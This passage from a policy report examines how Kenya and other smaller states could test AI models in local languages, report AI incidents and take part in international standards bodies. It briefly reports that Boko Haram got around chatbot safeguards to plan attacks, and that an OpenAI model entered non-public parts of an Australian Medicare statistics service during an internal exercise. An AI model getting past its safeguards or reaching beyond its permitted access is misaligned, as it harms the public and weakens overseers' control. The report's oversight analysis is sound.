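- an evaluation of whether health information systems that use AI help doctors and other clinicians

These projects focus on what happens after people start using a system, which the evaluation network's exercises barely covered. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a phrase used in some local languages when a pregnant woman's waters break, which translates literally as "thrown away water". A model that takes it literally could miss an emergency. A midwife in Malawi would know the phrase, which a tester in London would be unlikely to think of.

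The purchasing guidelines may matter most, because a ministry can refuse to buy a system that fails a test, which gives the supplier a financial reason to fix it. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the same audience that companies currently face no penalty for being unsafe.

The number of languages seriously limits local testing. Africa has more than 2,000, and Chenai Chair said that Masakhane, a research group for African languages, works on about 50. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how careful local testing could cover thousands of languages and keep up with new models. It probably can't, so testers will have to prioritize languages that people already use with AI in clinics, banks and public offices.

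A day before the launch, AI companies had agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers, including Sarvam AI. The first commitment is to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use the companies' AI systems, as Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) explains. India's IT ministry wants this evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second commitment is to evaluate models in many languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit it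 to years of work by language researchers and campaigners, but note that it isn't binding.

It is unclear how much the companies have delivered since February, because most published accounts of the commitments date from the launch. The commitments are also loose enough that a company could keep them without helping a safety tester much. Abhishek Singh of India's AI programme described the second commitment as covering "multilingual performance benchmarks". A company could publish scores for Hausa grammar or school exams without showing whether its model refuses dangerous requests in Hausa. Kenya couldn't learn from Africa-wide usage figures how many of its nurses ask a chatbot about doses. To be useful, a company's report would have to list the languages, the number of prompts in each and the model version, and report safety scores separately.

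### Access, sensitive results and money

Shared testing could make safety decisions easier for other countries to accept. If Kenyan and Indian testers had already seen the flaw in Fable 5 and agreed that it was serious, the American order to block the model would have looked less like a trade weapon.

For that, they would need to see a model before or soon after its release. Both exercises Kenya took part in appear to have used models already on the market, and Kenya has nothing like the US government's preview arrangement. In September 2026, however, it signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Kenya could use the declaration to ask for modest access, such as two weeks for a few named testers to try an unreleased model in Kiswahili on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic would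 keep the model's weights and learn about failures in a language its own staff might not be able to read.

Kenya would then have to decide what to do with the results. A prompt that reliably gets a model to write convincing scam messages in Kiswahili is as useful to scammers as to researchers. Under Canada's approach, Kenya would publish the failure rate and the method, and give the prompt itself only to the developer and the other institutes.

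A result can also offend a supplier or its government. The EU's AI Act requires foreign companies to document and assess their systems, and Dias notes that it has provoked threats of tariffs. Poorer countries that depend on aid would find such threats harder to withstand, and she thinks fear of them may discourage these countries from requiring tests at all. Publishing a test result is milder than passing a law, but a small institute might still hesitate to name an American model as unsafe. The network usually withholds models' names, which protects its members from such threats but makes the results nearly useless to buyers.

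Another difficulty is the number of overlapping bodies. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the Delhi launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. More have followed. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Kenya is working with Australia, Britain and other countries on a safety declaration, and that it plans a leading role in African efforts to protect children from AI. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* describes a new African council that will advise governments on AI rules and risks. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented the country in San Francisco, spoke in Delhi and announced the work on the declaration. One envoy can attend many meetings, but four testers have less time for testing each time a new network asks them for a report.

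Foreign money pays for some of this work. Britain's High Commission in Nairobi supported the drafting of Kenya's AI policy, and Microsoft promised infrastructure and data at the launch of the Global South Network. The network may well test Microsoft's products. Refusing the money would often mean not testing at all, because few of these governments have the funds to replace it. Testers can protect themselves by securing the right to publish before they start and by naming their funders in each report. A funder that makes models should have no say in which models the testers evaluate.

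### National or regional institutes

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if countries shared an institute. Dias reports initial AI trust and safety budgets of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, while Britain's institute received $65 million in 2025. Eight East African governments could match India's figure if each paid $250,000. A shared institute could keep a chip cluster in use and offer testers a career, which might persuade some to stay in the region. It would also represent a larger market when it asked a company for access. Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so much of the testing would serve all three.

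The early African proposals differ in scope. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini has launched a centre to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and rely less on outside assessments. Such a centre would need more skills and computing power to test frontier models for governments as well.

A regional institute also has weaknesses that more funding won't fix. It can't order a Kenyan ministry to submit a system for testing or to stop using one, and it may not be allowed to see Kenyan patients' records. Its members could easily agree that a model shouldn't help with fraud, but they would struggle to agree on which answers about a disputed election are acceptable. The host country might also resist a bad result for its national model.

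Splitting the work between national units and a regional institute would avoid most of these problems. Each country would have a unit of three or four people, probably inside an existing regulator, with a legal right to test any AI system the government buys. The unit would choose which risks to test for, write the prompts, rate the answers and handle any personal data. The regional institute would own the chips, run the large tests, check the statistics and negotiate with companies. Kenya already has most of the skills a national unit would need, and its draft policy would supply the legal powers.

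Countries with no testers of their own could use other countries' results. If Kenya tested a Kiswahili health assistant and published the prompts, the settings and the model's name, Tanzania would only need to retest the questions where its drug guidelines differ from Kenya's.

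## Reporting AI incidents

Testers catch only the failures they think to look for. Others appear once people start using a system, often far from the company that built it. Suppose the Kenyan health ministry's model misreads an abbreviation in a patient's note and tells a nurse in Kisumu to double a dose. A report of the mistake could protect patients wherever clinics use the same model, but it has to get through several steps first.

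### From a clinic to an international record

A nurse can report an AI error only if she notices it. If she trusts what the screen shows and the patient recovers, nobody learns that anything went wrong. Even if she notices the error, she may blame a typing mistake or the pharmacy. Her clinic may not know that its records software contains a language model, let alone which one.

The nurse then needs someone to tell, and most people go to whoever supplied the product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent and a government agency 10 percent. The nurse would probably call the clinic's IT contractor, who might restart the machine and do nothing more.

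If an official hears of the error, they have to write it down, find the log and check whether the model repeats the mistake. Someone then has to send the case abroad without breaking the law on patient data. Finally, the developer has to correct the model and clinics have to install the new version. Nobody can force clinics that run a downloaded copy to do so.

The percentages in this table are invented, to show how quickly reports can disappear before they reach an international record.

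| Step | How the report gets lost | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The patient recovers, or staff trust the screen | 50% |
| Attributing it to AI | Staff blame a typing error | 50% |
| Telling someone | Only the IT contractor hears about it | 20% |
| Recording and checking | The log is missing, or the official has no time | 40% |
| Sharing abroad | Privacy law, embarrassment or no foreign contact | 50% |

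Multiplied together, these figures give each failure a 1 percent chance of entering the record. If the same fault occurs 100 times, the chance that nobody records any of the cases is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent. It would take about 300 failures to make at least one record 95 percent likely. But if staff told the right person 40 percent of the time instead of 20, the chance that all 100 cases went unrecorded would fall to 13 percent.

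The calculation assumes the cases are independent, so reporting one doesn't affect whether the others are reported. But one official who wants to avoid trouble could suppress reports from every clinic in the country. In the extreme case, where either all 100 cases get through or none do, the chance that none is recorded is 99 percent. A newspaper story might prompt dozens of other nurses to come forward, but only after somebody has reported the first case.

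### The OECD's reporting form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has a common framework that any government can use for incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its product recall portal, its AI incident monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. It keeps ten criteria that appear in at least three of the four sources and adds 19 others to fill gaps. Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory.

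| Mandatory item | What the nurse might enter |
|---|---|
| Title | Assistant advised a double dose |
| Description | What the note said, what the model answered and what she did |
| How the AI system is related to the incident | Direct cause, or overreliance if she followed the advice without checking |
| Submitter | Her role, email address, employer and connection to the event |
| Supporting material | A screenshot without the patient's name |
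| Severity | A hazard if she caught the error in time; an incident or serious incident if it harmed the patient |
| Type of harm | Physical |

The country, the date, the system's name and version, its developer and the steps to reproduce the error are optional on the form. A busy nurse can therefore finish it faster, but she could complete every mandatory item without identifying the model that needs fixing. People also couldn't reliably count cases by country. Perset and colleagues let governments make more items mandatory in their own versions, so Kenya could require the country and the system's name and version. The clinic's contractor could fill in the technical details.

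The required submitter details are a harder problem, because a nurse who fears her employer may abandon the report when she has to give her email address. A Kenyan version could let the office that receives the report keep her identity to itself and pass on only her role.

The framework does not require anyone to report, and it does not override national privacy and security laws. Its long list of contributors includes people from India, Brazil and Mexico, but nobody listed under an African country.

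### How the two databases collect cases

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor finds its cases in the news. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Two OpenAI models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A third model writes each entry's summary and details from three articles, chosen partly by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. The OECD gives two conflicting figures for the number of new entries a day, 10 and 30.

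The nurse can't report her case to the monitor directly, because the OECD is still developing a process for public submissions. Corrections may also fail to reach the original entry, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. If a Kenyan inquiry found three months later that the pharmacy had caused the overdose, the original entry would probably still attribute it to the AI.

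The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, lets anyone submit a case, which editors review before publication. By 2022 it accepted reports in 133 languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, according to McGregor and Varela's *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (2022). Its menus were then only in English and Spanish, partly because the team didn't trust machine translation in the languages where it performed worst.

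Few people contributed in the database's early years. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that by May 2024 four named people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents. The most cited sources were The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times. Agarwal and Nene, who work for India's communications and defence ministries, also submitted a test case and found no incentive for people to submit reports.

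Both databases rely on public information. The Kisumu case would probably not appear in either unless a journalist or campaigner wrote about it.

### Africa's share of recorded incidents

African incidents averaged about 1.3 percent of the total in the OECD monitor and 4.2 percent in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026), an article on the AI Incident Database's blog. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, or about 18 percent of the world's population, which is roughly 14 times its share of incidents in the OECD monitor and four times its share in the AI Incident Database.

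AI use would be a fairer comparison, but reliable figures for Africa as a whole are hard to find, so internet use is a rough substitute. If Africans go online at about the same rate as Kenyans and Nigerians (35 and 41 percent), they make up around 9 percent of the world's internet users. Africa's share of recorded incidents is still well below that.

Neither comparison gives the true rate of harm. Population figures include people who never use AI, although a deepfake or an automated loan refusal can still hurt them. Figures for AI use count a student's essay and a hospital's dosing advice equally, and an hour of use in Yoruba may be riskier than an hour in English. Africa's share also depends on reporting elsewhere. If American newspapers doubled their coverage of self-driving car crashes, Africa's share would fall even if nothing changed there. To measure the rate, a health ministry would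 have to check a random sample of its model's answers, say 1,000 from different clinics, and count the dangerous ones.

Iradukunda, who studies AI governance in the Global South at the ILINA Program, blames weak monitoring for much of the gap. Most of the recorded African cases are deepfakes, scams and other harms involving false information, which are easier to discover than a fault in an AI system used by a hospital or tax office. The AI Incident Database's editors also search African news and fact-checking sites, which may explain why a higher share of its cases are African. If so, a few paid researchers reading local news could close some of the gap.

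A country with a lively English-language press can still be poorly covered in incident databases. India has such a press and more than a sixth of the world's people, but in May 2024 it accounted for only 2.3 percent of the cases in AIAAIC, another public database. The United States accounted for 47 percent, according to Agarwal and Nene.

### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to report

A minister who has launched a national model has little wish to publicise its mistakes. The ministry may also be the body that receives complaints about the model, as with Nigeria's N-ATLaS. Wei and Heim warn that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputations. Nurses and clerks have more to lose, and fear of reprisals is a main reason individuals don't report incidents, even when they are promised anonymity.

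A failure in a foreign model is less embarrassing for a government than one in a domestic model, but disclosing it may do more harm to the government's interests. A government negotiating with a company over a data centre might not want to publish the company's faults. It may also worry that reporting a fault will get the model blocked, since the United States blocked Fable 5 after researchers reported a weakness in its safeguards.

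When a ministry rents an AI model, the supplier often holds the logs that would prove an incident occurred, and it has little reason to share them quickly. The ministry could ask for a contract that requires the supplier to keep logs for 90 days and hand them over on request. If the ministry runs the model itself, it has the logs but may have no one who can interpret them.

Many countries also have no regulator with a duty to act on such a report. An official can ignore it without breaking any rule, but may commit an offence by sending a patient's note abroad.

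However, reports from one country can give others early warning, because developers sell the same models worldwide. Iradukunda describes a July 2026 report that the armed group Boko Haram, based around Lake Chad, had extensively used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks and to design and troubleshoot weapons. The group had found ways around the models' safeguards. It has ties to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, whose members have long shared methods across borders, so a technique that works in Nigeria may soon appear elsewhere. It is less clear how much the models added to the group's existing abilities, but their developers are all in the United States or China and could have learned a lot from evidence collected in the region.

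Early warning is a weaker reason to report incidents involving national models. A fault in N-ATLaS matters mainly to Nigerians and to other developers who build on the same version of Llama. When a warning helps people abroad, the government that reports bears the burden while others get most of the benefit.

A more selfish reason for a government to report incidents is to put pressure on suppliers. A company can easily ignore one complaint from Malawi. If five countries report the same fault in the same version of a product, each can cite the reports when demanding a repair or refund, and other buyers have a reason to delay buying. This works only if the reports name the product, which is another reason for governments to require it.

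### Mandatory, voluntary and confidential systems

Governments can require reports, invite them or promise to protect the people who send them. Some combine these approaches, for example in a voluntary system that is also confidential.

| System | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Captures deaths and other serious harm; gives a regulator grounds to act | Companies exploit vague rules, and someone has to enforce them |
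| Voluntary | Collects near misses and reports from users | Few people bother, and serious cases may be missing |
| Confidential | Reaches staff who fear punishment | Investigators may struggle to follow up, and the public learns less |

Mandatory reporting can change companies' behaviour. According to a study cited by Wei and Heim, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average where American companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

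In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California has since enacted a law on the subject. These rules may do little for Kenya. Under the EU's rule for high-risk systems, a company reports to the member state where the incident occurred, so the rule does not cover an overdose in Kisumu.

Voluntary systems can collect reports of errors that cause no harm, which are much more common than harmful ones. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. If the nurse in Kisumu catches the wrong dose in time, her report is as useful for fixing the model as one about an injured patient, and she has less reason to fear sending it.

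The best-known confidential reporting system is American aviation's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator, the FAA, handed it to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots or airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to penalise anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975.

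A health ministry should therefore keep the office that collects reports separate from anyone who can punish the staff who send them. That alone may not be enough. American railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because they compete fiercely and guard technical information. This doubt applies less to a system for nurses and clerks, who have no trade secrets to protect.

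A small state could use two separate systems. Without passing a new law, it could write a reporting duty into every public contract for AI, at first covering only deaths, serious injuries and major failures of a public service. A university or medical council could run a confidential phone line for everything else and pass cases on without names. Staff would need only one number, as with the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of anything from pollution to rail accidents and sends them to the right agency.

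### Regional schemes

Governments in Africa and Southeast Asia appear to have few, if any, regional systems for exchanging AI incident reports. The closest existing model may be in cybersecurity, where AfricaCERT connects computer emergency response teams across Africa. The Global South Network plans to classify gender-related harms, but that project won't collect cases.

Iradukunda suggests sharing incidents through the evaluation network, or through agreements with national AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. The network's members could check whether a reported fault appears in other languages. But Kenya is the network's only African member, and other countries would need a way to report incidents to it. Kenya could offer to pass on reports from Uganda and Tanzania, which also use Kiswahili.

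Agarwal and Nene want the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to develop common reporting rules with developing countries. The ITU's almost universal membership makes it a better forum than the OECD for writing a shared form, but it cannot make an AI company answer a complaint. The need to help developing countries with incident reporting also came up at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Costa Rica's technology minister argued there for connecting different national approaches rather than making them uniform. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab called the shortage of oversight capacity one of the least discussed divides in AI.

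### The US–China channel

The most prominent new arrangement for reporting AI incidents includes only the United States and China. In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", as China's foreign ministry (2026) announced in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*.

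In November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way to send alerts about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would also share testing methods. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

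A private line between Washington and Beijing makes sense for the first hours of a crisis. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. But the announcements give other countries no right to be told about an incident, even one on their own territory. Washington could warn Beijing about a dangerous fault in a model that Kenyan banks use, and the Kenyan government might learn of it from the news.

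OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia could expect answers because it has its own AI safety institute and close ties to Washington, but a smaller state might not have known whom to ask.

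George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the arrangement could set a precedent for other countries. The United States and China could also extend it themselves by sending a short notice to every country where the model was in use, once they had dealt with the immediate danger. The notice could name the product and explain how to reduce the risk without revealing secret technical details.

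### The autumn 2026 cyberattacks

Cyberattacks by people using AI agents rose sharply in autumn 2026. It is uncertain whether smaller states began to report more incidents as a result, because their published counts are hard to find. Kenya's Data Protection Act gives organisations 72 hours to tell the Data Protection Commissioner about a breach that poses a real risk of harm. A rise in attacks could therefore show up in the Commissioner's records even if nobody in Kenya filed an AI incident report.

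Most such attacks probably won't reach an AI incident database. A hospital can see that someone has stolen its files, but it usually can't tell whether the thief used an AI agent. The company that runs the attacker's model might know, unless the attacker was running a downloaded copy. Kenya's Commissioner could add a question to the breach form about whether the victim suspects AI and why, then publish monthly totals. The answers would often be wrong, but a jump in total breaches could still warn banks in Uganda and Tanzania to check their own systems.

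## Agreeing on international standards

Common standards would make it easier for countries to use each other's AI incident reports and test results. An incident report from Kisumu is more useful in California if both places describe AI faults in the same way, and Tanzania can rely on a Kenyan test only if it accepts Kenya's testing methods. Standards usually form in stages, and a small state has far more say in some stages than in others.

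Suppose national leaders sign a declaration that AI systems in hospitals should be transparent. Engineers then decide what that requires. For instance, a system that recommends drug doses might have to keep a record of every recommendation for a year. The engineers' text becomes a technical standard, which is not binding until a parliament writes it into law or a ministry writes it into a contract. Someone then has to check that the systems are keeping the records.

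| Stage | Who decides | What a small state has |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Diplomats and leaders | A signature that counts as much as anyone's |
| Technical standard | National standards bodies and their experts | A vote, if it joins as a full member; often few experts |
| Law or public contract | Its own parliament and ministries | Full authority at home, but little pull on foreign suppliers |
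| Testing | Regulators, institutes and buyers | The legal right to test, but often too few staff |

Countries that sign the same declaration may still mean different things by it. A representative of the Indian IT company Infosys told a UN meeting in July 2026 that "transparency" means explainable models in ISO's work but evidence such as system logs under the EU's AI Act. He said Infosys had tried to match such rules automatically and found that it had to compare individual requirements two or three levels down (UN, *Thematic discussion 3*, automatic transcript).

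### Votes and expertise in technical standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical standards, write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. The committee had 75 national members in 2025, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025). Of these, 49 were participating members, which vote on its drafts, and 26 were observers. More than a third of the 75 came from developing countries.

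The committee's chair, Wael Diab, describes the rule in a presentation as "one country one vote". An international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If all 49 participating members voted and nobody else did, 13 could block a draft. Developing countries might be able to gather 13 votes, but the business plan doesn't show how many of them are participating members.

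Helping to draft a standard matters more than voting on it at the end. The committee, SC 42, has more than 800 experts and had 61 projects under way in 2025. Kenya's small testing team could not read all those drafts, let alone send someone to each working group. About 250 people attend each full meeting, and half of them join online, which helps countries with small travel budgets. Singapore shows that a country with a small population can take part, although Singapore is also rich. IMDA's *Participation in international standardisation*, a list from Singapore's media and technology regulator, shows the country as a participating member of 11 ISO and IEC committees, including SC 42.

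Other organisations can follow the committee's work without a vote. ISO's list of these includes the OECD, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and at least eight European bodies, such as the European Commission and a trade union confederation, but no African or Southeast Asian regional body. Giving the African Union a seat would be a simple way to get drafts to countries that have no experts on the committee, although the AU would need a few people who could read them. The United States provides the committee's secretariat and its chair, who serves until the end of 2027. This gives the United States no extra votes, but American staff run the process.

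Several of the committee's newer projects are relevant to the states in this report, including work on incident reporting, a series of standards on testing AI systems, and a technical document on evaluating language software. The health group is also planning criteria for judging whether a clinic is ready to use AI. Kenyan reviewers have caught an AI judge misreading refusals in Kiswahili. If the people drafting the language document saw that evidence, they could recommend that native speakers check a sample of automatic scores, and any ministry could then write that check into a contract.

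### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Political declarations have come mainly from a series of AI summits. The details of the first three summits in the table come from *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, an article by the South African think tank Research ICT Africa.

| Summit | Who signed the main document | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 29 governments, including the EU | Safety of advanced AI |
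| Seoul, 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, for a statement on safety science | Safety institutes, with innovation and inclusion added |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries, without the United States or Britain | Access, jobs and the environment |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | Access and development |

The New Delhi meeting was the first of these summits in the Global South, as Fortune notes. Press reports differ on how many countries endorsed its declaration. India's IT minister counted 86 countries and two organisations on the final day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. EnterpriseAM later reported 89 countries and two organisations. Research ICT Africa gives 88 countries, a figure that probably counts the minister's two organisations as countries. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries,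 the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

The list includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. Kenya, Indonesia and Kazakhstan endorsed the text. Only 12 African countries appear on the list. South Africa is missing, and so is Nigeria, which signed at Bletchley.

The declaration contains no commitment to formally adopt frameworks for sovereign AI, although Research ICT Africa also writes that the signatories made one. The declaration mentions sovereignty once, in the preamble, where the participants promise to work towards a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". Its main initiatives are voluntary, and the signatories mostly "take note" of them. One of these, the Trusted AI Commons, would collect tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country could adapt. It could help a small testing team, but nobody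 has to contribute to it.

The declaration refers to "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and to industry-led measures, but it doesn't use the words "safe" or "safety". Some companies at the summit made separate promises about testing models in many languages, but governments promised no tests of their own.

The move away from safety began in Paris, under a French host, and two of the countries with the strongest testing institutes refused to sign even that summit's text. So the change did not start because India hosted the New Delhi summit or because many more developing countries took part. Research ICT Africa wants summits to treat hate speech, discrimination and damage to elections as safety problems, because these already affect Africans, and it calls New Delhi's commitments minimal. At least some of the demand for a broader agenda is therefore a demand for more safety work on different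 harms.

### The UN Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, which no comparable AI meeting had been before. Of these, 163 sent delegations, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

An independent scientific panel gave the delegates a preliminary report. Its 40 members, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, come from all five UN regions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recounts the panel's finding that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The panel also documented about 40 kinds of governance instrument, few of which have been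 tested for results. One member told the session that this fragmentation hurts developing countries most, because they depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit.

The panel's leaders chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but it leaves the Dialogue to choose remedies, which it has little power to do.

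| Outcome | Status |
|---|---|
| Four areas of "emerging convergence" | The co-chairs' observations; governments did not sign them |
| A second meeting in New York in May 2027 | Scheduled; the last one in the current mandate |
| A "Dialogue of Dialogues" to connect existing forums | Proposed |
| Minimum interoperability before the 2027 meeting | Proposed by Costa Rica |
| Open benchmarks for more languages, and compatible reports of corrupted training data | Proposed by Latvia |

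The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises the four areas as AI's promise and wider effects, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. These areas are so broad that a government could accept all four without changing any law or test.

Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, made a more specific proposal. She called for "minimal viable interoperability" by the next Dialogue, meaning that national systems would stay different but could exchange evidence. She listed five parts: shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in many languages. Countries could introduce these at different speeds. Later they might recognise one another's tests and certificates, so that a company wouldn't need a new audit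 in every market.

A small state could adopt existing work for most of the list. The OECD has an incident form, SC 42 has standards on terminology, and the evaluation network has tried out tests in ten languages. Risk categories will be harder to agree on. An adviser to the Emirati foreign ministry told the same session that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". The EU mostly looks at how people use a system, the United States works sector by sector, and other countries require companies to register their algorithms. Ten months is a short time to reconcile these approaches, though governments could publish a table showing how their categories correspond.

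Japan has begun something similar with Southeast Asian countries, comparing the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with ASEAN's framework for advanced models. A Japanese adviser said they had found far more common ground than gaps, and that social and cultural differences explained many of the gaps. He may not be impartial, since this is his own government's project, but the method is inexpensive and doesn't require any country to give up a national rule.

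Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports Costa Rica's idea because its parts are technical and "not overtly political". Some parts are, such as the date field on a form, but whether a chatbot that discusses elections is high-risk is a political question, and governments with nervous ruling parties will want to answer it themselves. An agreement could let each country decide how to classify such chatbots and still cover medical dosing, fraud and cyberattacks.

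### WAICO and Pax Silica

Ten days after the Geneva session opened, 29 countries, including Kenya, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Brazil, signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai. Eight more had joined by August: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That list comes from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a summary by a European project that follows standard-setting in China. By November the total was 38, and China was the first to approve the agreement formally, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

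WAICO's Council of members makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit observers. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: building members' AI skills and capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, adds that WAICO will work on harmonising technical standards.

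The agreement commits WAICO to safe and trustworthy AI in general terms, but neither summary mentions a duty to test models or report incidents. The Council could still set up a working group on testing or reporting. That would give China an obvious way to promote its own methods, since few other members have large testing programmes. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese standards.

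Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, began in December 2025 and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. It deals with chips, minerals and AI infrastructure more than with AI's behaviour.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty organisation based in Shanghai | Non-binding declaration, coordinated by the US State Department |
| Membership | 38 countries by November 2026 | 24 signatories by June 2026, including the EU |
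| What it offers | Training, open-source cooperation, links to suppliers | Closer ties on supply chains; grants of $1 million to $50 million |
| Testing or incident duties | None in SESEC's or RCC's summary | None in the account by Tanner and colleagues |

In November, ten governments signed another Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration, against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) links the declaration to competition with China.

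Policy specialists at a July discussion hosted by Brookings were unimpressed by both groups. Several asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan, and said many signatories mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Speakers called WAICO largely an exercise in optics, with few African participants. They were wrong about African participation, since ten of the 29 founders are African. They may be right about the optics, but WAICO was a week old at the time.

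The two groups also overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at its June summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Kazakhstan needs American chips and borders China, so it has obvious reasons to join both. Of WAICO's first 37 members, 19 had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration alongside the United States.

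### Kenya in two camps

Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the evaluation network, so it is the best available test of whether membership in rival bodies divides safety work or connects it.

The public record suggests that Kenya's Western partners did not distance themselves after it signed in Shanghai, as they might have if the camps were splitting. Shortly before the signing, Kenyan officials discussed AI cooperation and compatible data rules with the US embassy and American companies (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Meets US Embassy and AmCham Delegation on AI Cooperation*). Two months after signing, Kenya was preparing a safety declaration with Australia and Britain, Capital FM reported, and it signed its agreement with Anthropic the same month. Kenya will also host the next international summit on responsible military AI (Nyambura, *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for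 Africa*).

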